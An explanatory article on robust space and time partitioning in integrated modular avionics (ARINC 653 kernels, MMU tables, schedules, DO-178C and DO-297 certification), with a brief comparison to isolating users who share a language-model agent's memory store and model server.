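# Robust partitioning in integrated modular avionics, and whether language-model agents can be isolated in a comparable way

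## Shared computers in aircraft and shared state in language-model agents

Robust partitioning is a technique for running the software of several aircraft functions on one computer so that none of them can disturb another, even when software is faulty or hardware fails. It is used in integrated modular avionics (IMA), where functions such as flight management, fuel control and cabin air conditioning share processors, memory and networks. The manufacturer has to convince a certification authority that this sharing has not made the aircraft less safe. Language-model agents, programs built around an AI model that processes text and acts on the result, often serve many people from shared components too. This raises a similar problem, because one user's data or mistakes may end up in another's work.

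### From separate computers to shared ones

In the older, federated architecture, an aircraft has a separate computer for each function, such as the autopilot, flight management and the yaw damper (which suppresses side-to-side swinging). *Partitioning in Avionics Architectures* (Rushby, 1999), a study for the US aviation regulator and NASA, explains that these functions share almost nothing, so a fault in one computer or its software has hardly any path to another. The functions exchange only data, and designers can make the receiving function check that data and tolerate a faulty source.

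This arrangement takes a lot of hardware, because each function has to survive hardware faults by itself and so carries its own spares. Rushby gives four or more copies as typical for primary flight control and displays, three for the autopilot and automatic landing, two for flight management, and one for the autothrottle, which manages engine thrust. That could add up to 50 processors among the major functions of a large airliner. Aviation Today's *Europe's Vision of Future Avionics* (2006) reported that a large jet then had up to 50 systems and 100 processor boxes, and every box needs space, power, cooling and maintenance. A spare can stand in only for its own function, so one dead processor can keep an aircraft on the ground while dozens of others still work.

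Manufacturers moved to IMA largely to reduce the number of separate computers on board. Before the 787 first flew, Boeing said IMA had made the plane's avionics 2,000 pounds lighter than those of earlier aircraft of similar size. A shared computer with spare capacity also makes later additions cheaper. In Aviation Today's *Integrated Modular Avionics Less Is More* (2007), a Honeywell manager argued that as computers grow more powerful, it makes little sense to install another one for each new feature.

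Rushby thought that cheap processors were not reason enough to give every function its own, because separating functions can make them harder to coordinate. Thrust and pitch affect each other in flight, but the federated design gives thrust to the autothrottle and pitch to the autopilot, with no higher function to coordinate them. On older aircraft, the autothrottle and autopilot kept disturbing each other in turbulence. Rushby attributed part of pilots' well-known confusion over autopilot modes to this division, which he regarded as largely an accident of history.

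The Boeing 777, in service since 1995, was the first airliner with an IMA system. Its two cabinets of plug-in modules run ten functions, including flight management, the primary displays and central maintenance, according to Aviation Today's *Boeing Integrated Avionics Takes Another Step Forward* (2003). For the 787, Boeing planned to run up to 80 functions on a common core system, which replaced more than 100 separate units, according to Aviation Today's *Boeing 787 Integration's Next Step* (2005).

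Airbus spreads the work over a larger set of networked modules. Aviation Today reported that the A380's modules host 22 functions, with software from about 11 suppliers. Thales, which makes modules for Airbus, counts 21 functions on the A380 and 35 on the newer A350. AIN's *iDeck Simulator Lessens Risks During Airbus A350 Flight Deck Development* (2010), published while the A350 was still in development, reported that it has 21 processing modules of only two types, compared with seven types on the A380. AIN put the growth in functions at about 30 percent, while Thales's numbers imply two-thirds, so these counts are best treated as rough. They are also totals for a whole aircraft, and each processor hosts fewer functions.

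### What sharing puts at risk

Suppose a maintenance-logging program and a flight-control program run on the same processor. A bug could make the logging program write past the end of its own storage and overwrite data the flight-control program uses to compute its next command. The logging program could also get stuck in a loop and never give up the processor, making the flight-control program miss its deadline. Space partitioning prevents the first problem by stopping one application from changing another's code, private data or devices. Time partitioning prevents the second by stopping one application from changing the service another gets from a shared resource, including how long that service is delayed.

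Both hazards come on top of ordinary hardware failure. When a processor fails, every function on it stops, but a function with its own processor would have stopped too, and designers already plan for that with spares. Rushby points out that a fault that spreads can be worse than a failed processor, because a function that keeps running on corrupted data may do something harmful, whereas a failed one only stops. The path a fault takes may also be hard to see, as when two functions on separate processors seem independent but share a data bus. Krodel and Romanski (2007), in *Real-Time Operating Systems and Component Integration Considerations in Integrated Modular Avionics Systems*, found that an integrated system makes it easier to exchange information but can also introduce common failures and dependencies that a federated system would not have.

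The applications cannot provide the protection themselves. Rushby (2001) argued in *Modular Certification* that nobody can expect a failed program to keep out of another program's memory. The hardware and the operating system must therefore enforce the protection from outside the applications. On aircraft such as the 787, the operating system follows ARINC 653, the industry standard for keeping applications apart in memory and time.

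### Assurance levels

Regulators want more evidence when a failure would be worse. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), sorts failure conditions into five classes by severity and sets an acceptable frequency for each. According to the FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), the severity class determines the software's minimum assurance level. The levels, A to E, come from DO-178C, the industry's document on airborne software. Each level has objectives that the developer must meet and document, some with independent checking.

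The table below combines the FAA's frequencies with the objective counts in Ansys' *What is DO-178C*. The examples come from AdaCore's *What is DO-178B?*, which describes the previous edition, but the FAA treats the levels of the two editions as consistent.

| Level | Worst result of a failure | Accepted frequency per flight hour | Objectives (with independence) | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: multiple deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | about 1 in 1,000,000,000 or less | 71 (30) | Fly-by-wire control |
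| B | Hazardous: large loss of safety margin, serious or fatal injury to a few people | about 1 in 10,000,000 or less | 69 (18) | Fuel management |
| C | Major: significant loss of safety margin, possible injuries | about 1 in 100,000 or less | 62 (5) | Radio contact with controllers |
| D | Minor: slight loss of margin or extra crew work | about 1 in 1,000 or less | 26 (2) | Flight data recorder |
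| E | No effect on safety | no limit | 0 (0) | Entertainment |

The frequencies apply to the failure condition on the aircraft, while the level governs how carefully developers write the software's requirements, review its code and trace each test. One reason for regulating this work is that nobody could observe the top figure directly, since a billion flight hours is about 114,000 years of continuous flying.

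Sharing a computer complicates this scheme. Under the FAA guidance, an applicant must assume that any single failure will happen during any one flight, however improbable, and must show that it would not be catastrophic. The FAA also treats multiple failures as a single failure unless the applicant can show that they are independent. So if a bug in the maintenance log could also make flight control fail, the two failures count as one, and the aircraft does not comply. Rushby saw two solutions. Either every application on the computer meets the level of the most critical one, or partitioning prevents a failure in one application from affecting another. The first solution raises the number of objectives from 26 to 71 for a Level D program, and from none to 71 for an entertainment system, which defeats much of the purpose of sharing.

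Partitioning made the 777's shared computers possible. The aircraft's central maintenance function is at Level D, flight deck communications at Level C, and the gateway that converts data between its networks at Level A. Aviation Today reported that all three can share the same processing hardware and that their developers can still build and verify them independently. Partitioning also helps within a single function. If everything in an autopilot must meet Level A, designers have a reason to leave out useful extras such as continuous self-testing or advisory messages to the pilot.

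Some in the industry suggested that applications could share a computer without partitioning if all were at Level A. Rushby thought partitioning advisable even then. A bug can damage another application while the program that contains it works perfectly, so testing that program alone may never reveal the bug. Showing that software has no unintended effects is also generally much harder than showing that it does its job. And sharing a computer creates paths between functions that did not exist when the developers of each function assembled their evidence.

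Certification guidance was slow to address shared computers. Krodel and Romanski (2008) observed in their *Handbook for Real-Time Operating Systems Integration* that DO-178B was written for federated aircraft and covered only integration within one box. DO-297, the industry guidance on certifying IMA, filled that gap. EASA, the European regulator, accepts DO-297 with additions of its own, and its *AMC 20-170 Integrated modular avionics (IMA)* (2018) sets the goal of isolation between functions equivalent to what a federated architecture would achieve. EASA still counts a single application on an independently developed platform as federated. The IMA guidance applies once the platform hosts a second, independently developed application.

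### How an agent works, and what its users share

A language model is a program that takes text and computes a continuation. By itself it cannot open a file or send an email, and it keeps no record of earlier requests. An agent is a language model run in a loop by ordinary software called the harness. The harness builds the input text, sends it to the model and inspects the output. If the output is a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format to do something such as search a calendar or update a spreadsheet, the harness carries it out, adds the result to the text and runs the model again. The loop ends when the model outputs an answer for the user.

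The model's context window is the text it can take into account at any step. It usually holds the operator's standing instructions, the user's request, and the documents and tool results gathered so far. Because the window is limited in size and each new session starts with a fresh one, many builders add a memory store, which keeps records outside the model. The harness later searches these records and copies whatever looks relevant back into the context window.

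An office assistant might serve a company's sales, finance and personnel departments from a single memory store. A salesperson tells it that the standard discount is 15 percent, meaning the discount at next week's trade fair, and the harness saves a note. A month later, someone in finance asks for an invoice. The harness searches the store for anything about prices and puts the note into the context window, and the invoice goes out 15 percent too low. This happens without an attack or a component failure, and finance has no way of knowing that the salesperson's remark was added to the input for its request.

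Delays can spread between departments in the same way. If the personnel department has the assistant summarise 4,000 job applications, a one-line question from finance may have to wait, because the same computers, called the model server, run the model for both departments.

The assistant also has to keep one department's information from reaching another, a problem that aircraft designers can mostly set aside. A note about a planned dismissal, saved by personnel, might turn up in an answer to sales, which is harmful even if it doesn't affect the sales department's work. Partitioning in aircraft is meant to prevent one application from disturbing another, and Rushby gives an example of how this differs from secrecy. An application may start with its predecessor's leftover values in some processor registers, as long as its own software makes no assumptions about them. In computer security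 those leftovers are unacceptable, because they carry information from one party to the next.

### The common question and the evidence for it

In both cases, the parties may need to share some information, so the aim is not complete separation. A thrust reverser may need data from the engine controller, and all three departments may want the same list of public holidays. The question is whether the operator of a shared system can show that one party's activity, including its errors, does not affect what another party gets, except through channels the operator meant to open. Computer scientists call this property noninterference.

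In Rushby's account, partitioning still lets a faulty component send faulty data through a proper channel, so the receiving function has to be built to cope with it. Engineers can often do this for a sensor reading by checking that it is recent and plausible. This is harder for an agent because all of its input is text. The mistaken note about the discount, for example, would have passed any check on its format.

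Five kinds of evidence bear on the question:

- **Design analysis.** Engineers list every resource that two parties share and explain, for each, what stops one from affecting the other through it. The argument fails if the list leaves something out.
- **Proof.** A mathematical argument, often checked by computer, shows that a design or its code keeps the parties apart for every possible input, provided that its assumptions about the hardware and the surroundings hold.
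- **Test.** Testers run software that deliberately tries to break out of its partition, or plant text meant to mislead an agent. In a two-run comparison they run the same task with and without another party's activity and compare the results.
- **Measurement under load.** Engineers keep the shared processor or model server busy with one party's work and time how much another's slows down.
- **Service record.** Investigators and operators collect the failures that occurred in real use, along with the hours of operation or number of requests over which they occurred.

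## How an ARINC 653 platform separates applications in space and time

Engineers have to decide how much isolation is enough before they can gather evidence that applications are isolated. On a shared computer, each hosted application gets a partition, which is a fixed share of memory, processor time and devices. Rushby proposed a benchmark called the Gold Standard for partitioning, under which the shared computer should contain faults as effectively as an ideal system where each partition has its own processor and devices, and all data between partitions travels over dedicated lines.

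### A benchmark that engineers can test

The Gold Standard gives designers a goal, but it is less useful to the companies that write the applications. It requires their software to be as well protected as it would be on a computer of its own. Because that computer is imaginary, they can't run the software on it and compare the results. Engineers at the avionics manufacturer Collins suggested a version that refers only to the real machine. Rushby calls it the Alternative Gold Standard: whatever runs in the other partitions must make no difference to what an application does or how well it performs.

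A supplier of fuel-control software can check this by running its program twice on the real platform, first with the other partitions empty and then with them filled, perhaps with deliberately faulty software. Any difference in outputs or timing caused by the other partitions is a violation. Passing this test doesn't prove that the platform meets the standard, because the standard covers anything the other software might do and testers can try only some of it. If the platform does meet the standard, the supplier can develop and certify its program on an otherwise empty platform, and the results stay valid when other applications are added.

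The Alternative Gold Standard needs a qualification when applications exchange data. If the fuel program sends the fuel quantity to the cockpit displays, the displays should change when it sends a different number. Taken literally, the standard forbids this. Rushby concluded that it had to allow the effects of intended communication and exclude all others, which is what formal definitions of noninterference are meant to do. In a test, engineers can put small stand-in programs in the other partitions to supply the expected data.

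Rushby used the original Gold Standard, which focuses on what sharing adds, to define space and time partitioning. Space partitioning protects an application's code, devices and private data, whether the data is in memory or in transit. Time partitioning protects the service an application gets from a shared resource, including how fast the resource works and how often, how promptly, how regularly and for how long the application can use it. A program that gets its full 20 milliseconds of processor time has still suffered interference if another application has slowed its access to memory.

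EASA defines robust partitioning as a means of assuring the intended isolation "in all circumstances", including hardware failures, design errors in hardware or software, and anomalous behaviour. EASA's benchmark is the federated architecture, which is close to Rushby's Gold Standard. However, EASA goes further than Rushby on hardware. He saw partitioning mainly as protection against mistakes in other applications' software, and considered any protection against transient hardware faults a side benefit.

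### The kernel and the memory tables

ARINC 653 defines the interface between applications and the operating system. ARINC's *Avionics Application Software Standard Interface Part 1* (2005), an earlier edition of the standard's main part, limits ordinary applications to a fixed set of calls, known as APEX, for using the rest of the system. Several commercial operating systems offer these calls, including VxWorks and PikeOS. Beneath these calls, the kernel, the core of the operating system, enforces the separation. If all partitions shared a large operating system, a bug in it could affect every application. Rushby therefore preferred a small kernel that does little besides separating partitions, with most other operating system services running separately inside each partition.

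The kernel can control applications because the processor has at least two modes. In supervisor mode, software can execute every instruction, including those that halt the processor or change its memory protection. Applications run in user mode, where trying to execute one of these instructions normally transfers control to the kernel. Rushby warned that some versions of common processors had flaws that let a user-mode program halt or hang them, so engineers need to know the defects of the exact version they use.

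A circuit called the memory management unit (MMU) checks every memory access in user mode against a table of permitted addresses. The kernel keeps a table for each partition and loads the right one before that partition runs. ARINC 653 allows at most one partition to write to any given area of memory. *Towards a Lightweight ARINC-653 Research Platform Based on a Nanokernel* (Lefebvre, Ould-Bachir and Gohring de Magalhaes, 2026) gives a simple example of a memory layout, in which the kernel has 16 megabytes to itself. Each of two partitions has one megabyte for its code, which it can read and execute but not change, and another for its data, which it can read and change but not execute.

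Many operating systems build the MMU's tables at run time. On some processors, the MMU holds only a limited number of entries, and a program that uses an address outside them has to wait while the kernel fetches the missing one, which makes memory access times hard to predict. In *Robust Resource Partitioning Approach for ARINC 653 RTOS*, Cheptsov and Khoroshilov (2023) instead fixed all the entries when building the software, so the kernel only has to copy a partition's complete set into the MMU when it switches to that partition.

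On a 1.2 GHz avionics processor, copying 64 entries took at most 3,520 nanoseconds. Each interruption to fetch a missing entry would take at least 618 nanoseconds, so the fixed set is faster in any window that would otherwise have six or more interruptions. It also leaves fewer possible memory-system states to verify. The approach only works if a partition's memory fits within the available entries, but Cheptsov and Khoroshilov found that even a low-end processor with 16 entries had enough for real projects.

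Some devices, such as disk controllers, can bypass the MMU and copy data straight into memory, a process called direct memory access (DMA). A faulty program could make the controller write into another partition's memory. Rushby suggested wiring the device so that it can only produce addresses belonging to the partition that owns it, or putting it on a private connection. Some computers have a second MMU that checks memory accesses by devices.

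The kernel's own memory is also a shared resource. Blasum's *Partitioning in Safety and Security* notes that the kernel has to store information about each running program, so one partition could exhaust this space unless the kernel enforces quotas. In one kernel he describes, Fiasco.OC, partitions could share a page of memory only 2,047 times in total. If one partition used up all of these, another's request would fail. Blasum presents this as a way for two partitions to send each other secret signals. It would also violate the Alternative Gold Standard, because whether a request succeeds depends on a neighbour's activity. ARINC 653 avoids much of this problem because partitions set up what they need when they start, and APEX has no call for requesting more memory later.

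Devices need similar treatment. Programs control most of them by reading and writing particular memory addresses, so the MMU can reserve a device for one partition. If several partitions need the same device, Rushby recommends giving it to a separate management partition that checks their requests. He cites the Clementine spacecraft, which had no such check on a shared connection. A software fault sent garbage over the connection, a device treated it as a command to fire all the thrusters without limit, and the spacecraft was lost. The management partition becomes almost an extension of the kernel, so a fault in it can affect every partition that uses the device.

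### Dividing processor time

ARINC 653 divides time into a repeating interval called the major frame. Within it, each partition has one or more windows, each with a fixed start time and duration. Partitions have no priority over each other. Only the system integrator, which assembles the applications on the platform, can set the schedule. The major frame's length must be a whole multiple of each partition's period.

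In a hypothetical schedule for three applications, the displays need to run every 50 milliseconds and the fuel program and maintenance log every 100, so a 100-millisecond frame suits all three.

| Time in the frame (ms) | What runs |
|---|---|
| 0–20 | Displays |
| 20–35 | Fuel |
| 35–45 | Maintenance log |
| 45–50 | Spare |
| 50–70 | Displays |
| 70–100 | Spare |

The displays get 40 milliseconds in each frame and never wait more than 30 for their next window. The fuel program can wait up to 85 milliseconds. If a pilot presses a fuel-control button just after the program's window closes at 35 milliseconds, the program will not read the input until its next window opens at 120. The integrator can work out both limits before the aircraft flies, and they hold regardless of what the other applications do. This schedule wastes some time, because the fuel program cannot use the spare 35 milliseconds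 even when it has work waiting.

When a window ends, a timer interrupts the running program and gives control to the kernel. The kernel can save the registers, which are small stores inside the processor that hold the values in current use, and restore them at the partition's next window so that the program continues where it stopped. If each window is long enough for the program to finish its work, the kernel can instead restart the program from a known state. In both cases, the state in which the program resumes must not depend on anything outside its partition. The kernel therefore has to handle every register, including easily overlooked ones such as those that control how the processor rounds numbers.

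Switching can take little time. Loading the memory tables for the four occupied windows would take about 14 microseconds out of every 100,000, based on the longest copying time that Cheptsov and Khoroshilov measured. Saving registers and clearing other leftover data would add to this.

ARINC 653 gives partitions fixed time windows and schedules tasks by urgency only within each window. A more flexible scheduler that ran whichever task was most urgent, and limited each partition to, say, 20 percent of the processor, would respond faster to events such as the pilot's button. But Rushby noted that a faulty partition could use its quota in many tiny bursts, each of which takes time from the other partitions for switching. The kernel could count this switching time against the quota of the partition that caused it. Even then, the quota would guarantee each partition enough time, but not at the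 right moment.

A partition can contain several processes, and during its window the operating system runs the highest-priority process that is ready. These processes share memory, like the threads of an ordinary program (Zaeske, Siegl and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond Source Compatibility*). The platform protects the displays from the maintenance log, but it doesn't have to protect one part of the display software from another.

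Even with fixed windows, an interrupt meant for one program can take time from another. A signal from a fuel sensor might arrive while the displays are running, and even recording it for later uses a little of their time. Rushby proposes blocking such signals until the fuel program's window, or having the program check the sensor itself. ARINC requires that interrupts not disturb time partitioning, but acknowledges that messages from a data bus may interrupt a partition they do not concern.

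A DMA transfer can also continue after its partition's window ends. It may then compete with the next partition for access to memory, according to Rapita Systems, which sells tools for analysing software timing. In the invented schedule, a transfer that the log starts at 44 milliseconds has six milliseconds to finish before the displays run. A longer transfer could slow the displays, so the operating system must stop it or prevent it from starting. On multicore processors, partitions can run at the same time and compete for memory throughout their windows.

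### Permitted communication

Applications exchange messages through ports, which the integrator connects in advance, and they cannot open new connections during flight. The sender's code specifies a named port rather than the receiver's location, so the integrator can move an application to another computer without changing the code.

A sampling port holds only the latest message. This suits a measurement such as fuel quantity, where an old reading is useless once a newer one arrives. When the displays read the port, the operating system also reports whether the message is recent enough. A queuing port keeps messages in order until the receiver collects them, which suits separate events such as fault reports. If the queue is full, the sender can wait for a limited time or give up.

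The ports must also preserve partitioning. Rushby recommends a separate storage area for each pair of communicating partitions. If the fuel program and the log both wrote into one area belonging to the displays, a bug in the log could overwrite the fuel program's message. Where a sender can write directly into an area that the receiver reads, the receiver must also handle any data there, because a faulty sender could write anything at any time during its window.

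A process that waits for a message can get stuck even when all the memory checks work. Suppose a display process asks the maintenance log for a list of faults and waits without a time limit. If the log has failed, the process may never get to its other work. ARINC warns that this could be a partitioning violation. Rushby thought that partitions on a fixed schedule should never call each other and wait for the answer, but should leave a request, carry on, and look for the reply in a later window.

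### Two faults in the maintenance log

The health monitor is the part of the operating system that responds to faults. The integrator decides in advance whether each kind of error concerns a single process, a partition or the entire computer. For an error in a process, the operating system can run an error handler that the application developer wrote. For an error in a partition, it can restart the partition or shut it down. An error while switching between partitions concerns the entire computer, because the fault may lie in the mechanism that protects the partitions from one another.

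Suppose the maintenance log enters an endless loop at 37 milliseconds. It runs until 45 milliseconds, when the timer expires and the kernel takes control. The log can't prevent this, because the kernel controls the timer. The displays start at 50 milliseconds, just as if the log had finished normally.

The operating system may not detect the loop until later. Each process has a time capacity, the elapsed time within which it should finish. If the log's process started at 35 milliseconds with a capacity of 60, its deadline passes at 95. The log isn't running then, so the operating system acts when the log's next window opens, at 135. It reports a missed deadline to the log's error handler, which can restart the process. The handler runs in the log's own window, so recovery takes no time from the other applications. If nothing detects the loop, the log wastes its 10 milliseconds in every frame,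 but the other applications still get their full time.

This would work less well if the log could lock a shared device before it got stuck. The kernel would still take back the processor, but the displays might be unable to use the device. The kernel could break the lock, but Rushby points out that this might leave the device in an inconsistent state. This is another reason for a management partition.

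Now suppose the log calculates a wrong address and tries to write into the displays' data. The memory table that the kernel loaded at 35 milliseconds does not permit this, so the MMU blocks the write and hands control to the kernel, which reports a memory violation. The operating system can then restart the faulty process or the whole log, while the displays keep their data. If the wrong address had been inside the log's own data, the MMU would have allowed the write. The log might then have continued with corrupted records, and the health monitor might have had nothing to report.

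### What partitioning does not contain

Suppose a conversion error makes the fuel program report 12,000 kilograms when the tanks hold 9,000. The program sends the number through its permitted port, in the right format and on time. The operating system marks the message as valid because it checks the message's age, not whether the number is correct. The displays show the pilots the wrong quantity.

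This does not violate space or time partitioning. It is also consistent with the Gold Standard, because a fuel computer with its own dedicated line could have sent the same number. ARINC makes the receiving application responsible for checking whether data is fit to use. A range check would not help here if the tanks can hold 12,000 kilograms, so the displays would need a second measurement.

Judging whether a reading is too old is difficult because a one-second delay in altitude data matters more during landing than in cruise. Rushby describes a proposal by the computer scientist Hermann Kopetz in which the sender also states how long a value remains accurate. For example, if oil temperature can change by at most 1 percent of its range each second, and the receiver needs it to within 0.5 percent, an exact reading stays accurate enough for 500 milliseconds. The application that knows the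 sensor best then makes the judgement, but the receiver depends on it to get both the reading and the time limit right.

A platform partitioned for safety may still let one application read another's data. ARINC requires the platform to block writes outside a partition's memory, but does not require it to block reads. Blasum notes that blocking reads as well is straightforward, since the MMU checks each access anyway. This would keep the log from reading the displays' memory directly, although the log's own delays might still reveal something about the displays' activity.

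### Memory checks in software

Software fault isolation enforces space partitioning without relying on an MMU. Before an application runs, a tool examines its machine code and checks, once, each address it can determine in advance. For addresses that depend on values calculated during the run, the tool inserts instructions that check them just before use. Rushby cites a measured slowdown of only 4 percent from these checks.

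Software checks on memory access can make calls between partitions faster, because the kernel does not have to switch memory tables. But engineers have to analyse every application, whereas they can verify an MMU and its kernel once and use them for all applications. Rushby thought software checks might be worthwhile for adding a minor feature next to a critical function, because the critical function could then run unchanged. The checks cover only memory, so the platform still needs a timer to stop an endless loop.

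One objection to checking addresses in software is that radiation can flip a bit in an address after the check, whereas an MMU checks the address at the moment of use. Rushby calculated how much risk this adds. Let *p* be the probability that radiation hits a given application, and *q* the probability that a hit makes the application damage one of its neighbours. If the application has *n* neighbours of similar size, each is also hit with probability *p*, and a hit on one of them damages this application with probability *q*/*n*. The application's total risk is therefore about *p* + *n* × *pq*/*n*, or *p*(1 + *q*).

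The risk does not grow with the number of neighbours, and Rushby considered the increase too small to rule out the technique. He was more worried about radiation hitting a large MMU, where a single changed bit in the tables could repeatedly send one partition's accesses to another's memory. Where designers can choose the MMU, he recommended one that tolerates such faults or one that only checks addresses without translating them, so that two faults would be needed to break the partitioning.

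WebAssembly, a format for compiled programs first designed for web browsers, is a current form of software checking. The software that runs a WebAssembly program checks every memory access to keep the program within its own block of memory. Zaeske and colleagues, from the German Aerospace Center and Airbus, used a Linux-based demonstration system to run ARINC 653 applications in this format on several types of processor. They mainly wanted to let applications move between operating systems without recompilation. In their design, WebAssembly runs inside an ordinary ARINC 653 partition, so it adds a layer of protection and leaves the MMU and time windows in place.

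### What conformity to ARINC 653 establishes

ARINC 653 has six parts. Part 0 is an overview, Part 1 defines the required services, and Part 2 defines optional ones. Part 3 contains conformity tests, Part 4 defines a reduced set of services for simpler equipment, and Part 5 lists recommended capabilities for the operating system. The current edition of Part 1 is its sixth supplement, SAE International's *Avionics Application Software Standard Interface, Part 1, Required Services* (2024).

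An operating system can conform to ARINC 653 without providing robust partitioning. ARINC warned in the 2005 edition that compliance should not be taken as assurance of robust partitioning, and Rapita Systems quotes the same warning from the fifth supplement. The standard specifies which calls an application can make and how they behave. It assumes that the hardware can restrict access to memory, processor time and devices, but leaves the platform's developers to implement those restrictions. Cheptsov and Khoroshilov point out that it does not specify how an operating system should verify that partitions are isolated in memory.

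Conformity tests have the same limit. SAE International's *Avionics Application Software Standard Interface Part 3B Conformity Test Specifications* (2018), which covers the optional services, consists of inputs and expected responses. Such a test can show that a port returns the right error when its queue is full, but it would not reveal that a disk transfer runs past the end of a window and slows another partition.

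A system can handle ARINC 653 partition calls correctly before it isolates the partitions, as a research system built by Lefebvre and colleagues shows. They added the calls for managing partitions to a small open-source kernel, and these calls passed their tests, but they had not yet built the scheduler that would separate partitions in time. To check separation in memory, they confirmed that each partition's code and data were at the planned addresses, which does not show that the system would block a stray write. The system was an early step towards a research platform, and they did not present it as fit for flight.

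Partitioning also depends on how the integrator configures the finished operating system. If the memory tables give the maintenance log write access to the displays' data, the MMU will let the log overwrite that data, even if every APEX call behaves as specified. Evidence of robust partitioning therefore has to cover the particular processor, kernel and configuration that will fly. EASA's *AMC 20-193 Use of multi-core processors (MCPs)* (2022) counts a multi-core platform as integrated modular avionics only if it provides robust partitioning of both resources and time.

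## How certification argues that hosted applications cannot corrupt one another

The platform supplier for a shared aircraft computer may not know which applications will run on it, and the company that writes the fuel program may never see the maintenance log's code. Someone still has to convince the certification authority that a bug in the log cannot corrupt the fuel program. The guidance splits this argument into parts that each company can support with its own evidence, and one company is responsible for the whole argument.

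### What worries the authority

EASA lists seven concerns about shared computers:

- A fault in the platform, or in equipment on its network, may disturb or disable several functions.
- A failure may spread and cause further failures.
- Functions may depend on the same hardware, so their designs are not independent.
- Several identical modules, or the network, may fail together because of a common fault or design error.
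- Hardware and software that different teams verified separately may not behave as intended once combined.
- Poor management of resources may cause conflicts over access or unpredictable behaviour.
- Faulty isolation mechanisms, or a faulty configuration, may leave functions improperly separated.

EASA's argument relies mostly on three "pillars": proper allocation of shared resources, robust partitioning and fault containment. In the earlier maintenance-log example, the integrator allocates a 10-millisecond window, the timer and memory tables enforce the partition, and the health monitor contains a fault by restarting only the log.

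These measures do little about design errors shared by identical modules. The A350 has only two types of processing module, for example, so an error in one type could affect many modules at once while every partition stayed intact. Applicants have to address such errors in the aircraft's safety assessment, which EASA's IMA guidance does not cover. EASA sets no numerical target for partitioning, so it has to judge whether each applicant's evidence is good enough.

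### How DO-297 divides the work

RTCA, the US industry body behind DO-178C, published DO-297 in November 2005, and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, published the equivalent ED-124 in July 2007. Under this guidance, the platform supplier provides the computer and its operating system, application suppliers write the programs that run on it, and the integrator configures and combines the platform and programs. The applicant, usually the aircraft manufacturer, seeks the certificate and remains responsible for the whole installation. One company can fill several of these roles, and under the FAA's *Integrated Modular Avionics Development, Verification, Integration, and Approval Using RTCA/DO-297* (2013), the guidance applies even if it fills all of them.

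DO-297 has six tasks.

| Task | Subject | Contribution to the isolation argument |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Platform or module | Mechanisms that share and protect resources, with instructions for using them |
| 2 | Each application | Its resource needs, and evidence that it obeys the platform's rules |
| 3 | Integrated IMA system | Evidence that all the applications together obey the rules, and that the configuration is right |
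| 4 | Installation in the aircraft | Little that is specific to IMA |
| 5 | Changes | An analysis of what each change affects |
| 6 | Reuse | Evidence that an existing component suits a new project |

In Task 1, the platform supplier develops the partitioning, the health monitoring and the shared services. It cannot know every future application, so it claims only that the platform will keep applications apart if users follow certain rules. In Task 2, each application supplier states what its program needs from the platform and verifies that the program follows those rules.

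Task 3 covers problems that no single supplier can see. If three applications each need 40 milliseconds of processor time in every 100, each fits on the platform alone, but together they need 120. The integrator also has to confirm that the configuration gives each application what its supplier requested.

This division can save a lot of testing. One passage in ED-124 could mean that the integrator must test with all the applications on board. EASA instead allows applicants to integrate and verify each application independently, taking the platform's partitioning into account. The applicant's certification plan must justify any ground or flight tests it omits. The risk is that an omitted test would have revealed a flaw in the partitioning.

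Regulators let an applicant divide the work into different tasks if the applicant shows how its plan meets every DO-297 objective.

### The usage domain

The platform's rules make up its usage domain, which EASA defines as an exhaustive list of conditions that users must respect. If users respect these conditions, the module continues to meet its functional, performance, safety and environmental requirements, and its documented characteristics stay at the levels the manufacturer guarantees.

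The list for an imaginary platform might allow at most eight partitions and 200 network messages a second, windows of at least two milliseconds, and cooling air no warmer than 55°C. If an integrator created a ninth partition, the supplier's evidence would no longer cover the system, even if everything worked on the test bench. The integrator would have to produce new evidence or remove the partition.

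The usage domain also lets a supplier build a platform before anyone has chosen the aircraft. A strict reading of ED-124 would require engineers to settle the aircraft's functions first and derive the platform's requirements from them. EASA also accepts the reverse order, in which the supplier designs for an assumed use and the integrator later checks that the platform's rules and limits satisfy the real system's requirements.

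Robust partitioning has to hold despite software errors, so an instruction to application developers cannot be the only protection. The platform can enforce the length of a window with its timer, whatever the application does. But if the manual prohibits starting a disk transfer in the last millisecond of a window and the operating system doesn't block such transfers, a bug in the maintenance log could start one and slow the displays.

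### Conditions for partitioned software

DO-178C sets five conditions for partitioned software. An application must not be able to contaminate another's code, data storage or inputs and outputs. It may use the shared processor only during its scheduled time. A failure of hardware that serves only one application must not harm the others. Software that provides the partitioning needs at least the assurance level of the most critical application it separates. The system safety assessment must cover any hardware that provides partitioning.

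If developers cannot demonstrate the partitioning, they have to treat all the applications as one component when they assign its level.

The condition on assurance levels gives designers another reason to keep the kernel small. If the kernel separates Level A displays from a Level D log, all of the kernel's code has to meet Level A. Similarly, if the displays' timing depends on the log following the instruction about disk transfers, the log is helping to provide the partitioning, and its code arguably has to meet Level A too.

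Reviewers need a way to judge whether a particular design meets these conditions. In 2001 the Certification Authorities Software Team, a group of software specialists from several regulators, addressed this need in a position paper, CAST-2. The paper distinguishes protection, which works in one direction, from partitioning, which works in both. The displays are protected from the log if nothing the log does can affect them. The two are partitioned only if the log is also protected from the displays. By this definition, applications are never partitioned from the kernel, because a faulty kernel can damage any of them.

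CAST-2 also lists hazards for reviewers to look for. Timing hazards include endless loops, interrupts, frame overruns and competition for memory or devices. Data hazards include loss, delay and corruption, for example when a program writes past the end of a table. The list also covers control-flow errors, such as a jump into another partition's code.

### The partitioning analysis

Engineers use such lists in a partitioning analysis. For each shared resource, they write down every way a fault could pass through it, what prevents each one, and how they will verify that the protection works. The table shows part of an analysis for the imaginary computer that runs the displays, the fuel program and the maintenance log.

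| Shared resource | How a fault in the log could spread | Mitigation | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main memory | It writes to the displays' data | The MMU blocks the write | Review the memory tables and attempt writes on both sides of each boundary |
| Processor time | It enters an endless loop | A timer returns control to the kernel | Run a looping program and time the start of the next window |
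| Processor registers | It changes how the processor rounds numbers | The kernel restores all registers at each switch | Compare the kernel's code with the processor manual, then alter each register in a test |
| Disk controller | A long transfer runs into the displays' window | The operating system refuses transfers that cannot finish in time | Request the longest transfer at the latest permitted moment |
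| Kernel memory | It uses up the space for records about running programs | Each partition gets a fixed share at start-up | Review the code and request more than the share |

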